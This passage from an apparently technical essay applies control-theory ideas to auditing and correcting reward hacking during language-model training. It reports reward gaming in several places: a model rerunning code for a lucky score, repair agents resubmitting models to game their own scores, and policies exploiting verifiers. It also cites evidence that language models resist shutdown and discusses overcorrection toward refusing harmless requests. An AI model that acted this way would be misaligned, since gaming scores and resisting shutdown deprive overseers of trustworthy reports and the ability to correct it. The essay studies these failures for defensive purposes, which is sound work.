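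Control engineers want a wider margin than that. By the convention Mirkin reports, the fastest recoverable frequency should be 10 to 30 times the crossover frequency. With a 300-step interval, one cycle at the crossover frequency would then last at least 6,000 steps, the length of the whole run. For an error like the tank's, this limits the correction to about 31% of the measured error per interval. The convention is deliberately conservative, but it suggests that 20 evaluations allow only fairly gentle correction.

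Once sampling has made a fast cycle look like a slow one, no later processing can separate the two. The remedy is to filter the signal before sampling it. In a training run, developers could audit a few outputs from every part of the interval and average the results, instead of auditing the policy only at the 300th step. Averaging over 300 steps shrinks the 320-step swing from 4 points either side of the mean to about a quarter of a point. However, the audited outputs are then 150 steps older on average, which doubles the delay that the schedule adds. Wittenmark and colleagues likewise approximate one common type of filter as a time delay, and say that the designer has to allow for it.

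Developers could also inspect at irregular intervals. An extra evaluation at step 450 would have found a share of 2.7%, between readings of 9.7% and 8.8%, which is too sharp a dip to mistake for slow drift. Developers could also shift each evaluation at random by up to 100 steps either way, which raises the average wait for the next evaluation only from 150 steps to about 161. The readings would then scatter instead of drifting, showing that something is changing quickly, though 20 readings might not be enough to identify it.

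A cycle of exactly 300 steps is harder to catch on a regular schedule because every evaluation finds the same share. The swing is in what Mirkin calls the controller's blind spot.

### Small samples and late alarms

An evaluation can also miss an exploit that is present. If 1% of outputs use the exploit and auditors check 100 at random, the chance that they see none is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. On average they need 1.58 evaluations to see the first example, so the exploit goes unseen for about 323 steps rather than 150, and the small sample adds more delay than the schedule does.

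Seeing one example is often not enough to act on. Suppose auditors flag 1% of outputs even when nothing is wrong, and a new exploit raises this to 5%. The developers must decide how many flags in a sample of 100 should count as an alarm:

| Flags needed for an alarm | Expected false alarms in 20 evaluations at 1% | Chance of an alarm at each evaluation at 5% | Average extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
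| 2 | 5.3 | 96% | 12 steps |
| 4 | 0.4 | 74% | 104 steps |
| 6 | 0.01 | 38% | 481 steps |

The last column counts from the first evaluation after the exploit appears and applies to a share that stays at 5%. A growing exploit would set off the stricter alarms sooner, but it would have spread further by then. A threshold of four looks like a reasonable compromise here, though false alarms also do harm if each one leads to a patch for a fault that doesn't exist.

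Developers could instead pool the last four evaluations. This halves the random error in the estimated share, but the outputs used are 450 steps older on average. For the tank with a dead time of 300 steps, pooling lowers the largest stable correction from 100% of the measured error per interval to 62%. Auditing 400 outputs at a single evaluation reduces the noise just as much without using older data, if the team can afford it and the audit doesn't take much longer.

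### Reviewing transcripts in bulk

Automated review makes much larger samples possible. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary, reports that Anthropic used summarization tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview. A random sample of 300,000 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 outputs, though the tools would still have to detect it.

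Reading more transcripts does not by itself shorten the delay. A review after training ends can improve the next model or prompt a repair, but it cannot redirect the run that produced the transcripts. One of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, covers both a review of training data and monitoring for signs that a model thinks it is being tested. Monitoring can work faster than a review, but only if someone has decided which readings call for action. Wolf and colleagues evaluated their model at fixed checkpoints, regardless of the previous readings.

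### Acting on a trigger

An event-triggered controller acts when a measurement crosses a limit instead of at a set time. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Åström and Bernhardsson, 1999) gives the example of a satellite's thrusters, which can only be on or off, so the controller has to determine when to fire them.

For the tank, let $x_k$ be the error at the last event. The controller holds a correction of $Kx_k$ and takes a new reading when the error has moved too far from the old one:

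$$|x_k - x| \ge \sigma\,|x|$$

Until that happens, the held correction has the right sign and is at least $1-\sigma$ times as large as it should be. The error therefore shrinks for any $\sigma$ below 1. If the error grows by itself at a rate $a$, the weakened correction must still outpace the growth, so the stability condition is

$$K(1-\sigma) > a$$

For an exploit that doubles every 100 steps, setting $K = 2a$ and $\sigma = 0.4$ satisfies the condition. The trigger then prompts a new reading every 36 steps, compared with every 300 on the fixed schedule. Any dead time would require a more sensitive trigger, because each correction would be out of date before it took effect.

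A trigger like this can fire too often, because a tiny disturbance is enough to set it off when the error is nearly zero. In the worst case, which engineers call Zeno behaviour, the rule requires infinitely many events in a finite time. A practical design needs a guaranteed minimum time between events, because, as *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2017) points out, ruling out Zeno behaviour is not enough. If successive gaps were 1 second, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only finitely many events would occur in any finite time, but the controller would eventually have to react faster than any real device can.

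In a training run, the time an audit takes sets a minimum interval between audits. Patches need a longer interval between them, because an alarm stays on until the latest patch takes effect. It would therefore make sense to let an alarm start another audit quickly, but to wait longer before adding another patch.

### What a trigger gains over a schedule

Åström and Bernhardsson compared the two methods on an integrator, a tank-like system, whose error wanders at random. Its random change over a time $t$ has variance $t$. One controller measured the error at a fixed interval $h$ and held its correction constant between measurements. The other waited until the error reached a limit $d$ in either direction, then reset it to zero with an instantaneous push.

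The event-based controller acts once every $d^2$ units of time on average. For a fair comparison, they set $d^2 = h$, so that both controllers act equally often:

| Method | Variance of the error |
|---|---|
| Fixed interval, correction held | $\frac{3+\sqrt{3}}{6}h \approx 0.79h$ |
| Fixed interval, instant reset | $0.5h$ |
| Event-based, instant reset | $\frac{1}{6}h \approx 0.17h$ |

A controller that acts at fixed intervals and holds each correction until the next one produces $3+\sqrt{3}$ (about 4.7) times the variance of the event-based controller. Some of the event-based controller's advantage comes from its instant reset. When both controllers reset instantly, the ratio falls to 3, which is the fairer measure of what the trigger contributes. The advantage was larger for errors that grow by themselves, particularly when the controllers acted infrequently.

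These results assume that the controller measures the error continuously, without noise or overhead, and that each reset is perfect and instant. A training run would not meet these conditions. Checks at a fast fixed rate work nearly as well as continuous measurement if they are much more frequent than the resets. Requiring a minimum time between events does not necessarily remove the benefit either, since *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* found that controllers with such a minimum could still achieve a lower variance than periodic ones.

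The comparison also counts only the controller's actions, not the effort of observing the system. With proxy rewards, finding the true error often takes most of the effort. Developers can log the proxy reward at every step, but an audit takes people or extra computation, so they would be tempted to use the proxy reward to decide when to audit.

### When the trigger sees only the proxy

An alarm that goes off when the proxy reward falls would miss most exploits, because exploits raise the proxy reward. It probably would not have gone off in the legal-reasoning run described earlier.

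An alarm for a suspicious rise in the score does better only if the exploit raises the score faster than honest learning does. Suppose ordinary outputs score 0.60 on average and exploits score 0.90. As the exploit spreads from 1% to 10% of outputs, the average rises from 0.603 to 0.63. If ordinary progress adds 0.03 every 300 steps and the exploit takes about that long to spread, nobody could distinguish the two using the average alone. An exploit that earns exactly the score of a correct answer may leave no trace in the scores, in line with Moya and colleagues' proof about verifier records.

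A policy can also exploit noise in the measurement. *Reward Hacking* describes a model that reran the same code until it got a favourable result, with the note "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". The score improves even though the code is unchanged, so someone inspecting the run would have to measure the code again to detect the problem, because the logged score doesn't reveal it.

A better trigger uses information from outside the proxy, such as results on held-out tests or a sudden change in the kind of output that scores well. Even then, the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because the next exploit may not affect the signals the developers chose. Random audits on a fixed schedule protect against this, but they need the same staff as triggered audits.

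Under the original schedule, the team audits 2,000 outputs, 100 at each of 20 evaluations. If it audits 50 per evaluation and saves the rest for alarms, an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs and sets off no alarm goes unseen for about 610 steps on average instead of 323. Halving the random audits makes little difference for exploits that are already common, because 50 outputs almost always reveal them, but it considerably delays the detection of rare ones, which developers would most like to catch early.

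## A theorem on proxies updated at regular intervals

How often developers need to inspect a system depends on how fast it changes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) formalizes this in a simple model, proving that optimizing a fixed, incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm and that a human who updates the proxy often enough can guarantee an improvement.

In the model, the state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the human's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where the cost $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The human cannot change the world directly and has to work through a system that maximizes a proxy, which names only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. (For a policy in training, the attributes could be features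 of its behaviour.)

### Four attributes, two in the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

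Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The system uses all its resources throughout, so the squares of the four values always add up to 100. Within that limit, it takes the shortest route to the proxy's maximum, moving 0.1 units a day, measured as distance across all four attributes.

| Day | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
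|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 36 | 3.4 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 19.2 |
| 64 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 129 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 143 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy works well for the first 64 days, because the system trades plentiful attributes for scarce ones. After that, it gives up attributes that have become scarce to gain more of those that are now plentiful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

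### When the loss has no limit

The loss in this example stops at 14.1, because pushing diversity below zero would free no further resources. The general theorem covers worlds in which every cut to an unmentioned attribute frees something for the proxy. Its condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that no attribute can rise or fall forever while the state stays feasible and at least as good as $u$.

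If the condition holds, then for any fixed incomplete proxy and any $u$, however low, utility eventually falls to $u$ or below and stays there as the system drives the proxy to its maximum:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} U(s(t)) \le u$$

This requires at least one attribute missing from the proxy to have a low enough lower bound. If the compactness condition is not met, the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

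The proof starts with the state $s$ that has the highest proxy score among all states with utility of at least $u$. Slightly reducing an attribute the proxy omits and moving the freed resources to one it includes raises the proxy score. The new state must therefore have utility below $u$, since no state with utility of at least $u$ scores higher than $s$. A system that keeps raising the proxy score will eventually exceed the score of $s$ permanently, and every state with a higher score than $s$ has utility below $u$.

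*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on the lower bound. In its example, utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, and a state is feasible if $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. If $y$ cannot go below 0, utility ends at about 4.25, which is a loss from a start at $(3, 3)$ but a small gain from $(2, 2)$. If $y$ could fall to −100, utility would end near −96.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes assuming instead that some attribute the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy then leaves the world worse off than it started, but not unboundedly so. This result seems more useful for proxy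 rewards because it doesn't depend on infinite losses.

### Changing the proxy at intervals

In the interactive version of the model, the human sees the state every $\delta$ units of time and can then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the system off.

On its own, this guarantees nothing. A system could raise revenue by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ per day while cutting diversity by $1/\varepsilon$ per day. The proxy would improve, but for a small enough $\varepsilon$, utility would fall however soon the human checked again. The human can guarantee no better than a gain of zero, by switching the system off at once. Limiting the system's speed would cap the loss but would not guarantee a gain.

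Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it doesn't waste resources. Their supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), explains that such a system may still lower an unmentioned attribute, but everything this frees goes to the attributes in the proxy. The human then has to make sure that resources flow in the right direction, and can do so by comparing each attribute's sensitivity:

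$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

This sensitivity is the utility gained per extra unit of resource spent on attribute $i$. In the recommendation example it equals $1/(2s_i)$, so it is largest for the scarcest attributes. Revenue and engagement quality were the right choice from day 0 until day 64, when all four sensitivities were equal.

If the proxy names the $J$ attributes with the highest sensitivities and weighs them as the human does, any efficient improvement in the proxy also improves utility, as long as the state stays within some neighbourhood of where it started. If that neighbourhood includes every state within a distance $r$, and the system moves no faster than $v$, utility is sure to improve until the next update when

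$$v\,\delta \le r$$

In the example, the chosen attributes stop mattering most when an unmentioned attribute comes to matter as much as one of them. The distance to the nearest such state is the gap between the two pairs divided by $\sqrt 2$. On day 0 this distance is 4.2 units, which allows 42 days between updates at a speed of 0.1 units a day. By day 36 it is 2 units, which allows 20 days.

The permitted interval shrinks to zero as the system approaches the best state. But utility on day 36 is already 19.2 out of a possible 20, so a human who can't inspect more often could stop there and lose little. The theorem guarantees improvement, but no specific amount.

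To guarantee that the system reaches the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell must also assume that it holds every unmentioned attribute constant. The human then names the most and least sensitive attributes at each update. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, pointed out that holding attributes constant can itself be harmful. If a tree's height were unmentioned, the system would have to keep cutting the tree as it grew.

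### Old observations

The theorem assumes that the human sees the present state. Suppose instead that each observation is $\tau$ days old when the human uses it to choose a proxy. The system has already moved for $\tau$ days since the observation and will move for another $\delta$ days before the next update. The condition becomes

$$v\,(\delta + \tau) \le r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta \le \frac{r}{v} - \tau$$

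With a radius of 2 units and a speed of 0.1 units a day, a 14-day lag cuts the longest permitted interval from 20 days to 6. With a lag of 20 days or more, no interval is short enough. The whole interval is added to the lag, rather than half of it as in the rule for sampled control, because a guarantee has to hold at the worst moment and not just on average.

This extension is an illustration and not part of the published theorem, which compares later states only with the one the human observed. The extension also requires efficient trades to raise utility from every state in the neighbourhood, as they do in the recommendation example.

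The team could restore the margin by slowing the system. To keep the 20-day interval despite a 14-day lag, the team would have to limit the system's speed to 0.059 units a day. Pausing the system while people study each observation would also work, since the state would not change in the meantime.

### What the human has to know

The guarantee depends on the human choosing the right attributes at every update. The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that this requires knowing the true utility function, in which case the human could use it as the proxy. That slightly overstates the requirement, because the human needs to know only which attributes matter most at the moment and how to weigh those few against one another, not the whole of $U$.

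Even so, this is hard to do. Neth observes that people use proxies because some of what they value is hard to measure, but this method may require them to measure any attribute when its turn comes. The recommendation service's designers left out well-being because it was hard to measure. To correct the proxy on day 64, they would have to notice that well-being had become as scarce as revenue and then find a way to include it.

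*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a proxy that includes every attribute can still lead to a very bad outcome if it trades them off at the wrong rates. A post about the same work, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, gives the example of a system that buys ingredients for a restaurant. Its objective includes both meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

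Neth suggests a less demanding method that only requires the human to know whether utility is rising or falling. When it starts to fall, the human stops the system and tries to build a better proxy. This gives up the guarantee of improvement, and Neth warns that harm may show up late or have some other cause. In the recommendation example, suppose that the designers notice a fall only once it reaches 1 unit, and that their data are 14 days old. Utility falls that far on day 96, but they find out on day 110, when it is down to 17.9.

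### Visibility, speed and resistance

The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model sees the whole state, which is far more than a small audit reveals, and frequent updates are no substitute for this. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that propose changes to themselves, with an automated check that accepts or rejects each one. They construct a chain of accepted changes, each of which raises the score on a limited test but lowers the true score. More frequent checks of the same kind would approve the same changes. The human in the model avoids this only by seeing what the test leaves out.

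The limit on speed can also fail. A company that replaces its recommendation system overnight might move the state by 2 units in a day, and a more capable system might move it faster than the one the schedule was chosen for. Since the theorem limits distance, not time, it would make sense to update after a certain amount of change instead of a certain number of days. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (2026) tests such rules, among other schedules, for robots in changing environments. The human would still have to measure how far the state had moved, including in the attributes that the proxy ignores.

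Finally, the system must accept a new proxy or a command to switch off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement but do not prove that a system would meet it. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. The theorem does not cover a system that changes its behaviour in response to correction.

When its assumptions hold, the theorem supports the claim that continued correction can keep a proxy useful. It shows that regular updates are sufficient for this but, as the reviewer noted, not that they are necessary.

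### Why the limit does not predict oscillation

The product of speed and interval, $v\delta$, resembles the water tank's product of gain and delay, $KT$, in that halving one factor allows the other to double. But $KT$ is a pure number that determines whether successive swings grow, while $v\delta$ is the furthest distance the world can drift before the human next changes the proxy.

The theorem has no correction gain, because the human chooses the right attributes from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the proxy in proportion to an error. If the interval is too long, the proxy may stop helping before the next update, but the theorem does not imply that this update will overcorrect.

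The state can still swing if the designers keep changing the proxy near the best state. Suppose they always put the two scarcest attributes in the proxy and observe the state every 20 days. The system passes the balance point, the designers swap the attributes in the proxy, and the system comes back and passes the balance point again. The system moves 0.1 units a day, so it gets at most 2 units past the balance point, and utility stays at about 19.6 or above. If the observations are 14 days old, the limit rises to 3.4 units and utility can drop to about 18.9. The swings don't grow, because the system moves no faster when the error is large.

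Drift and oscillation also need different remedies. A gentler correction would settle an oscillating tank, but it would not help a proxy that goes out of date before anyone checks it again. Preventing that requires fresher observations, more frequent updates or a slower system.

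## Patching reward exploits from audits during training

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's setup, the human chooses a new proxy at each update. Developers who train a model against a verifier may instead keep the verifier and correct for the exploits that their audits find, so they have to decide how strong to make the correction. Moya and colleagues analyse this kind of correction for a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which are the exploits. Let $p$ be the share of all answers that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are exploits.

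### How exploits speed up their own growth

The verifier gives correct answers and exploits the same reward. Training can still favour one over the other, because all answers depend on the same parameters, and an update that makes one answer likelier changes the rest too. For correct answers ($G$), exploits ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$), let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the logarithm of each group's probability, which point in the direction that raises it fastest. If $z$ is the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to correct answers, then

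$$\dot z = p(1-p)\Big[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\Big]$$

Exploits become more common relative to correct answers when the bracket is positive. The first term can have either sign. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour exploits even more, as might happen if training taught neat formatting and the exploits were the neatest answers. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$. As exploits spread, they account for more of the reward used in training, which favours them further.

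Moya and colleagues tested this on a contextual bandit, a task in which the policy makes a single choice for each prompt. In one version the first term starts at −1 and the second at $4q$, so the share of exploits among accepted answers grows only if it is above 25%. Correctness rose along with the reward when this share started at 10%, and fell throughout when it started at 50%. When it started at 30%, correctness rose and then fell, because rising acceptance at first added more correct answers than the growing share of exploits removed.

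A late correction therefore faces a faster exploit as well as a more common one. In this bandit, the bracket is 0.2 when exploits are 30% of accepted answers and 1.0 when they are 50%. At the same acceptance rate, the ratio of exploits to correct answers then grows five times as fast. (Growth slows again as acceptance approaches 100%, because of the factor $1-p$.)

### Why verifier records cannot guide the correction

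Moya and colleagues proved that verifier records are not enough to determine whether exploits exist. A companion result shows that a controller relying on such a record alone cannot guarantee to reduce exploits without reducing correct answers, however long the record is. Suppose a controller uses the entire training record to adjust every update. If the labels were swapped, so that the correct answers became exploits and the exploits became correct, the verifier would still accept both groups. The record would be the same, and so would the controller's adjustments. Any update that removes exploits under the original labels would therefore remove correct answers under the swapped ones.

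The result is about what can be guaranteed, so a controller may still succeed on a particular task. Outside knowledge of the task may also show which labels are right.

A KL penalty has the same limitation. If the KL divergence from the reference model is $K$, the probability of an exploit can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. The penalty limits how far exploits can spread but does not push the policy away from them, and it helps little if the reference model already uses them often.

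### The audit-based correction

An audit supplies the missing label. From audited answers, Moya and colleagues estimate $\nabla p_H$, the direction that raises the probability of exploits fastest, and push the policy the opposite way. They first remove the part of this push that would change how fast acceptance is growing. At that moment, whatever probability the correction takes from exploits must go to correct answers. The correction is

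$$u = -\lambda\,P_\perp\nabla p_H$$

where $P_\perp$ does the removing and $\lambda$ is the correction gain. If $g_R$ is the ordinary training update, exploits decline when

$$\lambda\,\lVert P_\perp\nabla p_H\rVert^2 > \nabla p_H\cdot g_R$$

The left side is the rate at which the correction removes exploits, and the right side is the rate at which training adds them. The correction has to remove exploits faster than training adds them, as with any error that grows by itself.

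The theorem sets no upper limit on $\lambda$. Its bound on the exploits' share over time only falls as $\lambda$ rises, as one would expect of a loop without delay. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every exploit the policy produces and that the correction stays effective throughout. Partial coverage can be enough if the audited exploits point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

For a test on a language model, they trained Qwen2-0.5B to convert six digits into a 12-digit answer. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was an exploit. After 20 rounds, the averages on test prompts were:

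| Training | Accepted | Correct | Exploits | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 20 rounds | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% | – |
| Verifier reward alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% | – |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 293 |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 72 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. Random selection helped because any accepted answer could be audited. In a bandit where the set of audited answers was fixed, exploits were still common at the end when coverage was low, and came close to zero only at higher coverage.

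Removing the part that affects acceptance helped the language model less than the theory might suggest. The model finished with 98.4% correct answers without this step, slightly more than with it. However, the step sped up improvement. In a separate evaluation after five rounds, 85% of answers were correct with it and 66% without.

### Audits without delay

None of these experiments delays the audits. The language model's correction came from the same 16 answers as the training update it modified, and the bandit corrections always used the current policy. So the success of strong corrections here is not evidence that they are safe when audits arrive late. Moya and colleagues warn that a direction that opposes exploits at one stage of training may weaken or reverse as the policy changes.

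A delay would be easy to test by computing each correction from answers audited several rounds earlier. In the published figures, exploits rose from 56% of accepted answers to 98% in 20 rounds under verifier reward alone, so the ratio of exploits to correct answers grew by about 19% a round on average. At that pace, waiting five rounds for the first correction would let exploits reach about 76% of accepted answers.

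### The limits on gain, counted in rounds

A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published finding, shows what late audits would do to the choice of gain. Let $x_k$ be the exploit level in round $k$, measured from its target. Without correction it grows by a fraction $a$ each round. The developers remove a fraction $g$ of the level they measured, but the measurement is $d$ rounds old:

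$$x_{k+1} = (1+a)\,x_k - g\,x_{k-d}$$

For a delay of one round, trying $x_k = r^k$ gives

$$r^2 - (1+a)\,r + g = 0$$

The error dies out only if both solutions for $r$ are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is $g$, so $g$ must be below 1. At $r = 1$ the left side equals $g - a$. If this is zero or negative, the equation has a solution at or above 1, so $g$ must be greater than $a$. These two conditions are also sufficient, because the solutions are then either complex numbers of size $\sqrt g$ or real numbers between 0 and 1. The error therefore dies out exactly when the gain $g$ is between $a$ and 1.

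Suppose the level grows by half each round ($a = 0.5$) and the developers use a gain of 0.7. The level starts at 10, with no earlier corrections on the way:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 10 | 15 | 15.5 | 8.3 | −0.6 | −4.5 | −3.6 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The level rises by more than half before the correction reverses the rise, then passes the target and takes several more rounds to come back. With current measurements, the same gain would shrink the level by 20% every round without overshooting. With the delay, a gain of 0.4 is too weak to keep the level from eventually growing by 15% a round, while a gain of 1.1 is so strong that each swing is about a fifth larger than the last.

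For longer delays the equation becomes

$$r^{d+1} - (1+a)\,r^d + g = 0$$

A theorem named after Gauss and Lucas gives a limit that holds whatever the gain. If every solution of such an equation is smaller than 1 in size, then so is every point where the slope of its left side is zero. One of those points is $r = d(1+a)/(d+1)$, which is smaller than 1 only if

$$a < \frac{1}{d}$$

The gain does not appear in this condition, so once $a$ reaches $1/d$, no fixed gain works. This is the discrete-round version of the rule that growth rate times delay must stay below 1. If audits are two rounds late, no fixed gain can control an exploit that grows by half each round. An exploit that grows by 10% a round can be controlled with a delay of up to nine rounds, but at nine rounds only a very narrow range of gains works.

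If the error does not grow by itself ($a = 0$), this is the equation for the water tank measured at intervals, and the gain must be positive and below

$$2\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi d}{2d+1}\right)$$

At this limit, the level oscillates steadily with a period of $4d+2$ rounds. The table compares these limits with those for an error that grows by 25% per round.

| Delay in rounds | Stable gains, no growth | Stable gains, 25% growth |
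|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2 | 0.25 to 2.25 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.35 | None |

The model is optimistic in one respect, because it treats each correction as a single push. Many patches stay in the reward and push again every round. Suppose each audit adds to a standing penalty in proportion to the error, and the total penalty determines how far the level moves each round. For an error that does not grow by itself, and with no delay at all, this gives

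$$x_{k+1} = (2-g)\,x_k - x_{k-1}$$

The product of the two solutions is now 1, so the swings never die out, and any delay makes them grow. To avoid this, developers would have to start reducing the penalty while the error is still shrinking, before it changes sign.

### Traits that can miss in both directions

Only some faults can have negative levels. If a reward model overvalues long answers, the policy's answers become too long, and a patch that is too strong can make them too short. Overcorrection can also make a model that complies with harmful requests refuse harmless ones, or make a flattering model needlessly contrary. The policy can miss the target for traits like these in either direction, so both limits on the gain apply.

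Reading an answer key is different. In any given attempt the policy either reads the key or doesn't, and it can't do so in fewer than 0% of attempts. Take the gain of 1.1 that was too strong in the earlier example, with the same growth and delay:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded trait | 10 | 15 | 11.5 | 0.8 | −11.5 | −18.1 |
| All-or-nothing exploit | 10% | 15% | 11.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

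A correction strong enough to make the graded trait oscillate removes an all-or-nothing exploit. The gain still has a lower limit, because a weak correction lets the exploit spread, but the upper limit no longer applies as long as the exploit stays at zero. In practice, the policy may keep a small probability of using the exploit, which may grow again if developers relax the patch. The policy may also find a different exploit.

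An excessive correction can still suppress legitimate behaviour, as the penalty on stored tables did. For instance, a policy can be more or less willing to open test files, so developers can overshoot when they correct this. They would miss the overshoot if they measured only how often the policy reads the key.

In the digit task, an answer either copies the hint or does not, so the task could not show the exploit rate overshooting, even with late audits. An experiment on overcorrection would do better to use a quantity such as answer length, with a target that the policy can miss by writing answers that are too long or too short.

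### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) learn a patch for a hand-written reward in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. One of their simulated tasks is to control self-driving cars where an on-ramp joins a highway. The proxy reward is the average speed of all vehicles, and a policy that maximizes it blocks the on-ramp so that traffic already on the highway never has to slow down.

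In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, then pairs the policy's runs with runs from a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. An evaluator picks the better run in each pair. The method then fits a correction to all the choices so far and adds it to the original reward.

The fitting is designed to change the original reward as little as possible. When that reward already ranked a pair of runs correctly, the fitting is meant to leave both runs' rewards unchanged. When the ranking was wrong, it lowers the worse run's reward in preference to raising the better run's. When ordinary fitting was used instead, the repaired reward began to favour poor actions by the reference policy, and performance became less stable. Each round also fits the correction from scratch, so patches do not accumulate as they would if developers kept adding penalties.

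If the policy stops changing between rounds, the method guarantees that it is at least as good as the reference policy. The guarantee requires that choices between runs are error-free and based on how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour, and that every pair of runs the two policies could produce is compared. The theorem does not show that the policy will stop changing, so it does not rule out a lasting oscillation. A separate result bounds the total loss during learning, but only for a variant with extra exploration that the experiments did not use.

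In tests on traffic, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and a small grid world, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end and always outperformed its reference policy. In the insulin test, however, training for longer on the patched reward eventually made performance worse, presumably because the reward could still be exploited.

Several of the rival methods oscillated or got worse as they collected more comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to small changes in the reward that caused large changes in the policy. Delayed feedback is an unlikely cause, since each round's comparisons came from the policy trained on the latest reward. In the round-by-round model, a high enough gain causes oscillations even with zero delay. That would fit their explanation, but nobody measured the gain.

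These experiments provide little evidence about how long people would take, because a program made all the choices using the true reward. Collecting that many choices from human experts would have cost too much.

### How fast automated repair can be

AI agents can now do some of the repair work in hours. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small language models, including flattery, reward hacking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours.

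For all ten faults, the best-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed fixes for seven of the faults and had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

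The agents also sometimes gamed their own scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of attempts, and in most of these an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a lucky result. None of the reported fixes came from a cheating attempt.

In a trial on a larger system, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

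In this trial, Chen and colleagues rejected any fix that made the model refuse harmless requests more often, which guards against overcorrection on a graded trait. Their checks on the small models were looser. Instruction-following scores fell after all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and the check would have missed most drops smaller than about 11 points. Some fixes may therefore have done damage that a larger test would have caught.

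The times cover repair and some retraining, but not detection or diagnosis. Each agent began with a description of the fault and several benchmarks for measuring it that people had already chosen and inspected. Suppose a team takes ten days to notice an exploit, three to diagnose it, seven to build a patch and four to retrain. If agents cut the patching time to two days, the correction delay falls only from 24 days to 19.

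Faster repair could even make overcorrection more likely if audits stay slow, because a team could issue more patches before seeing the effect of the first. To shorten the earlier stages, Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, though someone would still have to find those examples.

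## Four rounds of reward-model retraining in an experiment

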